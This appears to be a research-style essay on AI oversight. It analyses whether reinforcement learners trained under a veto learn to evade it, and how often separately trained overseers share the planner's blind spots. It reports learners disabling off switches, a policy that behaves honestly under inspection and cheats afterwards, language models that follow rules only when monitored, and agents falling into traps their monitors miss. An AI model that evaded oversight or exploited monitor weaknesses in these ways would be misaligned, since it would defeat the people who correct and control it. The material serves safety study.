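Proposition 16 is the only result so far that could rule out a collective agent, but for language models its application depends heavily on what the diagram includes. Suppose several frozen models send each other messages over many rounds. If the diagram includes every message as an input, the models' rules never change, and the proposition can exclude a collective agent even if the messages contain a plan to get around the overseer. If the diagram shows only the latest round, what the models learned from earlier messages appears as a change in their rules, and the proposition no longer applies.

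## Whether a planner trained under a veto learns to resist it

In Paulson's set-up, the planner finishes training before the overseer is added. Suppose instead that training continues with the overseer in place. If the planner is the agent and the veto is part of its surroundings, the planner should learn to get round refusals much as it learned to get round furniture. If the whole robot is the agent, the veto is a step in how that agent chooses, and the planner has nothing to get round. The two readings differ mostly in wording for a robot that has finished training, but they lead people to expect different behaviour from one that is still being trained.

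Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that a planner trained under a veto may or may not learn to resist it, depending on its learning rule.

### Adding the veto to a decision process

Langlois and Everitt study reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The usual model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, such as a robot's possible positions, and a set of actions. For each state *s* and action *a*, it gives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*) and the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability π(*a* | *s*) of choosing action *a* in state *s*,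 and the best policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

This model assumes that the robot does whatever the policy chooses. Langlois and Everitt drop the assumption by adding an action-selection function, *P*(*a* | π, *s*), the probability that the robot performs *a* in state *s* when its policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process.

A veto is easy to write in this form. Let *v*(*s*, *a*) be the probability that the overseer accepts action *a* in state *s*. If the robot stays idle after a refusal, then for every action except staying idle

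*P*(*a* | π, *s*) = π(*a* | *s*) × *v*(*s*, *a*)

and the remaining probability goes to staying idle. If the planner can try again until something passes, we divide each accepted action's probability by their total, so that they add up to 1. Langlois and Everitt's own example of a constraint has this second form.

The function can depend on the whole policy as well as the current proposal, so it can represent an overseer that examines the planner's network before letting it continue. It can also represent worn motors or any other damage that changes what the robot does.

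### Four objectives that come apart

Langlois and Everitt compare four objectives a learning program might pursue. In an ordinary Markov decision process, all four lead to the same best behaviour, but they can lead to different behaviour once something can change the planner's action.

We can show the differences by extending the earlier four-plan example to let the planner choose where to work. It picks a building and then proposes a single plan: disabling the off switch (worth 10 to it), taking the metal-lined tunnel (9), taking the corridor (7) or staying idle (0). In the main building, the overseer rejects only the plan to disable the off switch. In the annexe, the overseer's camera is broken and it accepts every plan, but the detour makes each delivery worth 5 less. We ignore discounting.

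Direct reward maximisation looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

π = arg max E[*R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …]

Evolution strategies work this way. They try out whole policies, measure the reward each one gets, and produce variations on the best. Nothing in the formula separates the veto from the rest of the world, so the learner accounts for the veto wherever it affects the reward. It can steer towards states where the veto constrains it less, which Langlois and Everitt call an adversarial state incentive. It can also shape its proposals, or even the structure of its network, to avoid triggering the veto, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. In the example, this learner stays in the main building and proposes the tunnel, for a reward of 9. If the overseer recognised the tunnel too, the learner would propose the harmless corridor, because its reward of 7 is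 more than the 5 available in the annexe.

Q-learning pursues a different objective, Bellman optimality. It keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that follows from performing *a* in state *s*, and adjusts these estimates until they satisfy

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

where *s*′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next actions *a*′. The action-selection function doesn't appear. The estimate for each action comes from occasions when the robot really performed it, and the equation assumes that the best next action will go through. The solution is therefore the best policy for a world without an overseer, even though all the training took place in a world with one. In the example, the learner enters the main building for the sake of the plan worth 10, proposes it, and gets nothing when the overseer refuses. More training doesn't change this.

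Sarsa is a similar method that uses the next action the policy takes instead of the best one. Under a veto this could mean two things. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the planner would propose next, so the veto again drops out of the equation, and the method ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the action the robot actually performs next:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[*Q*(*s*′, *a*′)], with *a*′ drawn from *P*(· | π, *s*′)

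Here the veto affects the value of future states but not the comparison between current proposals. Once the learner is in the main building, it still ranks disabling the switch first, as if the plan were sure to be carried out. But it has learned that the robot ends up idle there, so it values the main building at 0. It therefore goes to the annexe and disables the switch, for a reward of 5.

| Objective | Building | Proposal | Reward | Effect of the veto on what it learns |
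|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward maximisation | Main | Tunnel | 9 | Avoids places and proposals that lead to costly refusals |
| Bellman optimality (Q-learning) | Main | Disable the switch | 0 | None |
| Virtual policy value (Virtual Sarsa) | Main | Disable the switch | 0 | None |
| Empirical policy value (Empirical Sarsa) | Annexe | Disable the switch | 5 | Avoids places where refusals are costly |

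Empirical Sarsa's equations may have no solution. Langlois and Everitt give a case in which an override occurs only if the policy always picks a certain action. The override then makes that action look bad, but the action looks best if the policy picks it any less often, so no policy is stable.

The results for Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa also require the robot to keep performing every action in every state, without limit. If the overseer always rejects plans to disable the switch, the robot never disables it, and the planner's estimate of that action's value stays where it started. The example therefore assumes that the overseer occasionally lets each plan through during training. With a real robot this would mean allowing some harmful acts, so engineers would probably want to do this training in a simulator.

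### Cheating on a simulated test

Langlois and Everitt tested the four methods in a small game about oversight. The learner first chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. In simulation, the learner earns 0 for completing the task honestly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, it earns 2 and 3 for the same actions. When the learner reaches the real task, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the learner loses 3.

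Each method had 100 training runs of 10 million steps, and every run of a given method ended with the same policy. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules of the game.

| Method | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
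| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

A policy that was honest everywhere would average a reward of 1.8. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa began with the intended behaviour because of the order in which the program broke ties, then switched to behaviour that earned less reward. Only the evolution strategy earned more than an honest policy would, by behaving well under inspection and cheating afterwards, and it needed far more training data to do so.

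Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably the most desirable of the four, since the supervisor can see from their failures that the reward is flawed. A planner that keeps proposing to disable its switch is useless for deliveries, but its owner can see that something is wrong. This benefit depends on the overseer catching the attempts, because if the veto fails, a planner that ignores it is as harmful as it would be without one.

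### The off switch and the whisky

The paper's other two tests come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments by Jan Leike and colleagues. In one, a robot walks to a goal through a narrow passage where a supervisor stops it half the time. The robot can prevent this by taking a longer route over a button that disables the interruption. In the other, a robot on its way to some gold can drink whisky for a small reward, but 90% of its later actions are random.

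Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch but avoided the whisky. Some Virtual Sarsa runs alternated between strategies in the off-switch test, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

No method did well on both tests, because the two problems are mathematically the same. In each, something other than the policy changes the robot's actions, and a method either takes account of this or doesn't. A planner that learns not to take account of vetoes will also ignore the risk of damaging its own motors. A delivery robot, for example, could drive down a flight of stairs because the shortest route would be best if its wheels kept working.

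Engineers can sometimes avoid the trade-off by choosing which action to record. Suppose the planner proposes disabling the switch and the robot stays idle. If the training program records "stayed idle, reward 0", Q-learning learns nothing about disabling the switch. If it records "disabled the switch, reward 0", Q-learning learns that this proposal yields no reward, and the planner proposes the tunnel next time. The veto is then part of the environment the planner learns from. Engineers could therefore record the executed action after a veto and the proposed action after damage, as long as they can tell vetoes from damage and each change to the action depends only on what the policy does in the current state.

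Leike and colleagues saw this when they trained Rainbow, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and A2C, which adjusts its policy directly. A2C learned to press the button that disables the interruption, although this raised its total reward by only about 4 in a task where reaching the goal gives a reward of 50. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, but only after the researchers changed their code to record the executed action.

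A fine differs from a veto in this respect. In another of the *AI Safety Gridworlds* tests, a supervisor is present half the time and deducts 30 points if the robot takes a forbidden short cut. Both Rainbow and A2C learned to take the short cut only when the supervisor was absent. The supervisor didn't block anything, so the fine was part of the reward, which Q-learning takes fully into account. If an overseer also deducted points for bad proposals, the planner would therefore stop ignoring it, and that protection would be lost.

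### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

Some of these results appeared in an earlier form in Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). The paper describes a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside, which is more important and earns a larger reward. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it in. The robot may learn to stay inside and sort boxes, although its owner would like it to keep working outside whenever the weather is dry.

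Suppose a robot with a discount factor of 0.5 can earn 0.9 per step in a quiet place, where no operator stops it, or 1 per step on a route where an operator sometimes does. Without interruptions, the route is the better choice, because it is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and the quiet place is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. In Orseau and Armstrong's version of this example, interrupting the robot at least half the time reduces the route's value to 1.75 or less. A learner that counts the interruptions as part of its task will therefore choose the quiet place and avoid the operator.

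In "Safely Interruptible Agents", Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. A learner is safely interruptible if, however often it has been interrupted, it eventually acts as though it will never be interrupted again. They proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa isn't. Their modified version of Sarsa, Safe Sarsa, learns from the action its own policy would have chosen instead of the one the operator imposed, which is essentially what Virtual Sarsa does.

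The proof requires interruptions to be random, so that the robot still explores enough, although their probability can rise towards 1 over time. Orseau and Armstrong also showed that an idealised learner, which needs far too much computation to run on any real computer, could be made safely interruptible in every deterministic world that a computer could simulate. This is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent learner must resist interruption. But they left open whether methods that search directly for good policies, which are now the main way of training language models by trial and error, could also be made safely interruptible.

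Leike and colleagues had attributed the difference between learners to whether a method learns the value of the policy it is following (on-policy) or of the best policy (off-policy). Langlois and Everitt showed that this isn't the deciding factor, since Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores the veto. Their framework also covers overseers that respond to the whole policy, like the supervisor in the simulation game.

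### When engineers want the planner to adapt

People who build robots often hope that a planner will learn from its overseer. They use safety filters, which check each proposed action and usually replace an unsafe one with a safe one rather than just blocking it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a planner may never learn to act safely itself if the filter is added only after training, but may come to rely on the filter if it trains with one. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) likewise notes that a planner trained with a filter may perform badly without it.

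*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) recommends training and deploying the planner with the same filter. It treats the filter as part of the environment, so the planner learns what its proposals lead to once the filter has acted. The paper proves that a planner that learns the best policy in this filtered environment does as well as the best safe policy, without any unsafe act during training. It also cites earlier findings that a planner unaware of its filter may keep attempting blocked actions, which makes the robot jerk back and forth. Those findings support McKenzie's doubt that Paulson's robot would work as well with its overseer as without one.

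Two recent robotics papers describe this kind of adaptation. The robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid needless corrections. *FAITH* (2026) trains its planner with PPO, a method also common for language models. The planner's reward has no safety term, and the method relies on the planner adapting to the filter's interventions.

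The proof by Oh and colleagues assumes a perfect filter, which corrects every action that could lead to disaster and leaves all the others alone. A planner can safely learn what such a filter lets through, because everything it lets through is safe. In the example with two buildings, the reward maximiser would propose the corridor if a perfect overseer covered both. But if the overseer misjudges the tunnel, the same learning leads the planner to the tunnel. The same training can therefore produce cooperation with a filter or evasion of it, depending on the filter's mistakes. *FAITH* acknowledges that its learned filter only approximates the ideal one, so its guarantee doesn't extend to the deployed robot. Policies have learned to defeat learned filters that they trained under.

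### Language models trained while somebody is watching

Most reinforcement learning of language models in 2025 and 2026 uses policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and the training program makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in its better attempts. Of the four objectives, this is closest to direct reward maximisation, because the method doesn't assume that the next action will go through. If a monitor blocks a command, the transcript still contains the command, followed by the refusal. Training on this transcript makes the model more or less likely to propose that command again, so the model learns about the monitor as part of its environment. We should therefore expect training to favour commands that the monitor accepts and situations that it doesn't cover.

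The comparison isn't exact. Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, in a game with three levers that give rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The game tends to pull whichever levers the policy makes unlikely. The evolution strategy learned to exploit this by mostly choosing the worst lever, and scored 0.55 on average. REINFORCE scored −0.54, slightly below Q-learning's −0.46, and Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to later work. If REINFORCE learned from the lever the game pulled, as the other methods did, the result may not carry over to language models, which learn from what they wrote.

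In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tested language models in a related situation, with a reviewer instead of a veto. They first trained Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, to try to help as many people as possible over time, follow rules only for the sake of their results, act on realistic probabilities, and know how oversight works. They then gave the model three jobs in which a company rule made it serve some users badly. In the sales job, for instance, it had to push a paid plan on customers who needed only the free one.

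A file showed whether anyone was monitoring the session, and a document warned that breaking the rule could halt the model's deployment. The researchers then trained the model with 20 steps of reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good work and for following the rule. Somebody was monitoring every training session, so a model that always followed the rule received the same reward as one that followed it only when watched. The table gives the difference between how often the model followed the rule when monitored and when not, averaged over four runs.

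| Job | Gap before reinforcement learning | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a subscription | 10 points | 95 points |
| Saving code without fixing its errors | 1 point | 61 points |
| Passing sensitive questions to a weaker model | 18 points | 43 points |

After this training, the model's written reasoning in 92–100% of monitored sessions treated following the rule as a way to deal with oversight. The behaviour also carried over between the three jobs. A control model without the first three traits showed no such gap in two of the jobs after the same training. It showed some gap in the third, which the researchers attribute to following the policy, not to reasoning about oversight. So reinforcement learning strengthened a tendency from the earlier training and doesn't seem to have created it. However, the control had received much less training overall, which weakens the comparison.

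There are other reasons for caution. One run of the coding job ended with a gap of only 2 points, and in some runs the gap shrank during training. The researchers chose the wording of each job partly because it brought out this kind of reasoning, and they used other AI models to classify the reasoning without checking the results against human labels. The result held fully on one other model and partly on another, but not on the Nemotron models.

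This experiment is relevant to what happens when oversight stops, but it isn't evidence that a language model learns to get proposals past a veto, because no overseer blocked anything. In the absent-supervisor test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the short cut earned more reward when the supervisor was away, and the learners had practised in both conditions. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' model got no reward for behaving differently when unmonitored and had no practice at it during reinforcement learning. A planner trained only under an overseer might similarly behave well because of the overseer, and its makers couldn't learn this from its training rewards.

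### Retraining the planner on its own deliveries

These results support Paulson's claim in *Why Instrumental Goals are not a big AI Safety Problem* that a planner is safer if it never trained with the overseer, provided it is then frozen. Orseau and Armstrong likewise say that interrupting a finished policy is easy and that the difficulty lies in interrupting one that is still learning. A planner trained by reward maximisation gains most from this separation, because it would otherwise learn what the overseer misses. Engineers could get a similar benefit with Q-learning even if they trained the planner under the veto.

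But a planner trained without the overseer may still have been trained with an off switch. If people sometimes switched the robot off during training, a reward maximiser could learn to disable the switch, as A2C did for a small gain. It would then be deployed with this habit, and the overseer would have to catch every attempt. Paulson doesn't restrict how the planner's makers train it, but some methods would leave the overseer much less to do.

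The protection also lasts only as long as the planner isn't trained on data that the overseer has shaped. Companies have good reason to retrain a planner on records of its work, which show real buildings and real mistakes. Suppose that in 100 errands the planner proposes disabling the switch 50 times, the tunnel 10 times and the corridor 40 times. The overseer rejects disabling the switch and accepts the other two plans. If engineers retrain the planner to imitate its successful errands, it will propose the tunnel 20% of the time, twice as often as before, although nobody meant to reward evasion.

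If they also weight each errand by its worth to the planner (9 for the tunnel and 7 for the corridor), the tunnel's share rises to about 24% after one round of retraining. If they repeat this with fresh records each time, the share passes half after six rounds. This happens even if the planner has no concept of an overseer, because the records contain only plans that the overseer let through.

Leaving out the errands with refusals doesn't help, because that is how the tunnel's share doubled. Orseau and Armstrong also warn that removing interrupted episodes from the training data is likely to introduce a bias. Engineers who want to keep Paulson's separation could use the records to build a better simulator and retrain the planner there without the overseer. They could also use Q-learning and record the executed actions, though the planner would then learn nothing new about plans that the overseer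 always rejects. Continuing a language model's usual reinforcement learning on the deployed robot would end the separation, because each refusal would help determine what the planner proposes next.

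## How much a separately trained overseer catches

A planner can exploit its overseer's mistakes, so the value of a veto depends on how many mistakes the overseer makes and on which proposals. Suppose a planner makes 100,000 proposals, of which 1,000 are harmful. An overseer that misses 5% of the harmful ones accepts 50, so 0.05% of all proposals cause harm, compared with 1% without an overseer.

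This calculation needs the overseer's miss rate on the harmful proposals this particular planner makes. Suppose half of them come from mistakes the two models share, such as not knowing that metal blocks radio signals. If the overseer accepts 75% of these and 5% of the rest, its overall miss rate is 40%. Then 400 harmful proposals get through, or 0.4% of the total. Engineers who had tested the overseer only on dangers it recognises well would see eight times as many harmful proposals get through as they expected.

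If the overseer also rejects 2% of the 99,000 harmless proposals, it makes 1,980 false blocks and 950 correct ones, so only about a third of its blocks are correct. A person who investigates them will find nothing wrong about two times out of three, and may stop looking carefully. At the same 2% rate, 64% of harmless 50-step errands will be falsely blocked at least once, assuming the errors are independent.

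Even so, the overseer is easy to justify. It prevents 950 harms but makes 1,980 false blocks, so, leaving aside its running costs, it is worthwhile if an average harm is more than about twice as bad as a false block. With a 40% miss rate, the harm would have to be a little over three times as bad. A disabled off switch is far worse than a late parcel, so even a mediocre overseer is worthwhile. The miss rate matters more for deciding what else the robot's makers can safely allow it to do.

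Retries raise the risk further, as the earlier four-plan example showed. If the overseer misses 5% of harmful proposals and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts at the same harmful aim gets through is about 40%. If its verdict depends only on the aim, not the planner's wording, the chance stays at 5%.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured this kind of dependence in a verifier that marked a language model's eight answers to each maths problem. The verifier's errors on the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, so its eight verdicts were worth about 1.7 independent ones. If an overseer's misses were equally correlated, ten attempts would succeed about 13% of the time under a standard statistical model in which the miss rate varies between aims.

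That figure is only a rough guide, because marking maths differs from judging actions. The verifier's errors were highly correlated for answers it had to parse, such as fractions and intervals, but hardly correlated when it only had to tidy up the formatting. A planner that switches from disabling the off switch to driving through a metal-lined tunnel also changes more than the wording of its proposal, so the overseer's errors on the two plans may be closer to independent. Correlated errors also mean that an overseer that has wrongly blocked a harmless plan will probably block it again when the planner rephrases it.

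### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers relied on independent errors long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. If each program fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, any two programs will fail together on only one input in a million.

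John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in 1986 whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, each of which had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs. The programs were individually reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and as many as eight failed on the same input.

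The students worked separately, but some parts of the problem were hard for everyone, and different people made mistakes in the same places. A separately trained planner and overseer could do the same. Language models also have more in common than the students' programs did, because they learn from much of the same text.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In one dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

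Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers allowed for these similarities. A model from Google and one from the company Writer had no publicly stated connection, yet they gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

This matters for an overseer that checks the planner's answer by working out its own, because it accepts a wrong answer exactly when it makes the same mistake. Suppose the overseer is wrong on 20% of the questions the planner gets wrong. If the two models chose among the wrong answers at random, the overseer would miss about 7% of the planner's errors. If they agree 60% of the time when both are wrong, it misses 12%. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they had one model mark the others. It overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it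 marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct.

Errors in the answer key may explain part of the agreement. If the key is wrong, two good models can both give the right answer and be marked as making the same mistake. Such questions would make up a larger share of accurate models' apparent errors, so they could exaggerate the trend, though they are unlikely to explain all of it.

The 60% figure applies only to questions that both models got wrong. It doesn't show how often that happens. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an earlier measure that does. In its simple form it is

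κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

where "observed" is the share of questions that the two models both get right or both get wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent. Suppose each model is right 90% of the time. The expected share is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If the observed share is 91%, κ is 0.5, and each model is wrong on 55% of the questions the other gets wrong. With independent errors, that would be 10%.

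Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability each model assigns to each answer. They divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the trend. They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, and every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

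More recently, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the correlation between different judges' errors. The correlation averaged 0.24 for judges built on different models. It was 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges trained from the same base model by the same method, with only the random seed changed.

If two models each err at rate *m*, and their errors have correlation ρ, each errs on a share *m* + ρ(1 − *m*) of the cases the other gets wrong. The table applies this formula to two overseers that each miss 5% of harmful proposals.

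| Relation between the two overseers | Correlation of errors | Share of one overseer's misses that the other also misses | Harmful proposals that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 5% | 0.25% |
| Different models | 0.24 | 28% | 1.4% |
| Same base model, trained separately | 0.37 | 40% | 2.0% |
| Identical | 1 | 100% | 5% |

The same formula applies to a planner and an overseer if we count the planner's failure to notice that its own plan is harmful as an error. If both were built from one base model and were as closely related as those two judges, an overseer that misses 5% of harms on average would miss about 40% of the harms the planner had overlooked. Paulson's robot has a separately trained overseer, but separate training helps much less if both models start from the same weights.

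Adding overseers helps less than one might hope. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a finding by Kohli that nine leading judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. Similar judges can also outvote correct ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the majority was wrong on 319 items of one benchmark, and for 150 of them, removing a single group of similar judges corrected the majority.

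Choosing a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised "decision models" from two vendors and found that the two types tended to make errors on the same items. One vendor had warned that its model might read some wording too literally. Language models told to watch for this still repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors.

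Some evidence, however, suggests that different models often make different mistakes. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of three leading models from different companies overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested how well three judges spotted flaws that researchers had inserted into chains of reasoning. All three rarely missed the same flaw, and combining the judges might catch more than 98% of the flaws.

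These findings conflict less with the others than they seem to. If two judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about 5% of the cases where at least one is. If that overlap is 16%, the correlation between their errors is about 0.2, close to the figure for different models in the table. Combining judges is also less attractive if any one of them can block a proposal, because each added judge can add false blocks. The judge with the highest detection rate in *C2-Faith* also raised a false alarm on 29.6% of the sound chains.

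### What the overseer has to know

An overseer can also miss a danger because it lacks information that the planner has. As McKenzie argued, the overseer may need to model the world at least as well as the planner does. Even this may not be enough if the overseer is trained on human judgements.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu illustrate the difficulty in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) with a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. In one possible plan, a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may be able to predict the theft, but people who judge the plan by the camera footage will approve it.

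An obvious remedy is to train another model, a reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" People can score the reporter only when they know the answer. Training could produce a reporter that translates what the AI has worked out about the diamond, or one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Both get perfect scores when the camera shows the truth. They differ only when the camera misleads, and in those cases nobody can supply the correct answer for training. The scores therefore give no reason to expect the first kind of reporter.

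Paulson's robot has the same problem in the metal-lined tunnel. Even an overseer that has worked out that the metal will block the signal may accept the plan if engineers trained it to predict what people would approve. They can avoid this for the switch by training the overseer on real tests of the switch, but other harms are harder to test for, such as a change to a company's accounts that nobody will notice for a year.

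Paulson replies that a weaker overseer is still worth having if it can check every movement in real time, which no person can do. Much of the harm an agent might do is also easy to recognise, and checking a plan can be much easier than finding a good one.

An experiment by Goel and colleagues also supports this reply. They trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had specialised in the task. The larger models improved most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes to begin with. The smaller model got some questions right that a larger model got wrong even after training on the correct answers. A larger model trained on the smaller model's answers got 42% of these questions right. A weaker model can therefore have learned things a stronger one hasn't, and an overseer chosen because it differs from the planner may catch more mistakes than a stronger one that resembles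 the planner.

### An overseer on a desktop computer

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested overseers on agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The user's request is always harmless, but an agent can do damage while carrying it out. For example, if a user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, deleting all the browser's history would complete the task but also erase history the user wants to keep.

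The researchers first gave the overseers 324 separate actions that people had labelled as appropriate, irrelevant to the task, or unsafe. The best overseer, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, chose the right label 79.9% of the time. An overseer should block both irrelevant and unsafe actions, so confusing those two labels does no harm. The published scores imply that Gemini accepted only about 10% of the actions it should have blocked and rejected about 4% of the appropriate ones.

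They then paired it with an agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 45 tasks that each contained a trap like the one in the YouTube example. The agent could complete all of these tasks when there was no trap. Without an overseer, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and did damage in 17. With the overseer, it again completed 28 safely and did damage in 15, and the other two runs ended early. The overseer changed the outcome of three tasks. It turned one harmful run into a safe one, stopped another harmful run, and stopped one run that would have been safe.

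The overseer therefore prevented damage in only 2 of 17 harmful runs, although it had rejected nine-tenths of the bad actions in the first test. With so few runs, the true share could be as high as about a third, still far below its rate in the first test. Many of the bad actions in that test came from another model that the researchers had told to propose something irrelevant or unsafe. In the full tasks, the bad actions came from an agent that had fallen into a trap, and its overseer usually fell into the same one. No overseer did well on actions from the trap tasks in the first test either. This looks very much like the shared blind spot in the opening calculation, even though two different companies made the models.

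### Attacks, dangerous commands and rules

Overseers do much better when the harm comes from outside the user's request. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model of 4 billion parameters to check each action before an agent performs it. The model was tested partly on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email. Across two benchmarks, it reduced the attackers' average success rate from about 23% to about 5%, while the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by only 2.8 percentage points. An injected instruction to send the user's files to a stranger has nothing to do with what the user asked for, which probably makes it easier to notice than a careless way of doing the requested task.

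The result was less favourable on AgentHarm, a benchmark in which the user asks for something harmful. The agent's score for harmful behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but the share of harmless tasks it completed also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%. None of the other overseers tested on this benchmark achieved a clearly good balance between preventing harm and allowing harmless tasks.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, found that an overseer can also offset a danger of making an agent more capable. They gave agents written instructions for ordinary work, such as how to upload a file. On average, the agents' success on harmless tasks rose by 10.3 percentage points, and so did the share of harmful requests on which they did something unsafe. A check before each action reduced that share by 24 to 46 points, depending on the benchmark,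 and the agents kept some of their gains on harmless tasks.

Overseers also differ in how they balance missed harms against false blocks. The next table uses accuracy figures from Zheng and colleagues. Its last column shows what share of each overseer's blocks would be correct if 1% of proposals were harmful. StepGuard's figures come from a separate comparison in the same paper, so they're only roughly comparable with the rest.

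| Overseer | Misses | False blocks | Correct share of blocks at 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | 1.2% | 73.5% | 1.3% |
| ShieldAgent | 3.6% | 57.7% | 1.7% |
| StepGuard | 13.6% | 21.6% | 3.9% |
| TS-Guard | 25.3% | 5.6% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B, with no special training | 77.8% | 1.1% | 17% |

AgentDoG misses few harmful actions, but it rejects nearly three quarters of harmless ones. False-block rates are probably lower in ordinary work, since safety benchmarks tend to include harmless actions that look risky. StepGuard made many false blocks in this comparison but caused the agent to fail few ordinary tasks in the prompt-injection tests. Reducing false blocks can still be very valuable. When the researchers changed StepGuard's training to balance misses and false blocks, attacks succeeded 0.3 points more often, while the agent completed 5.4 points more tasks on one benchmark and 6.7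 on the other.

StepGuard also bears on Paulson's reply. Although it is small, it judged actions and records of whole tasks about as accurately as OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.4. A small overseer with suitable training can therefore do well on dangers its makers know how to describe. The result doesn't show that it would recognise a danger that takes a better model of the world to detect.

Some overseers consist mainly of hand-written rules. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes one with 170 rules for commands and other computer actions, and an optional language model for unclear cases. It reached 95% accuracy on Yang's own 300 test scenarios. *AgentTrust* v2 (Yang, 2026) tested rules on new examples, most of them attacks that look like ordinary work, and the rules were right only 48% of the time. Four language models scored between 84% and 85% on the same examples.

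Yang explains this by separating commands that are always dangerous from those whose danger depends on purpose or context. Erasing a whole disk is dangerous whoever does it, so a rule can block it. But a program that sends a usage report to its maker may use the same command as one that sends stolen data to an attacker, with only the address changed. Adding more rules raised the overall score to 56% but did not improve scores in the categories that depended on purpose or context.

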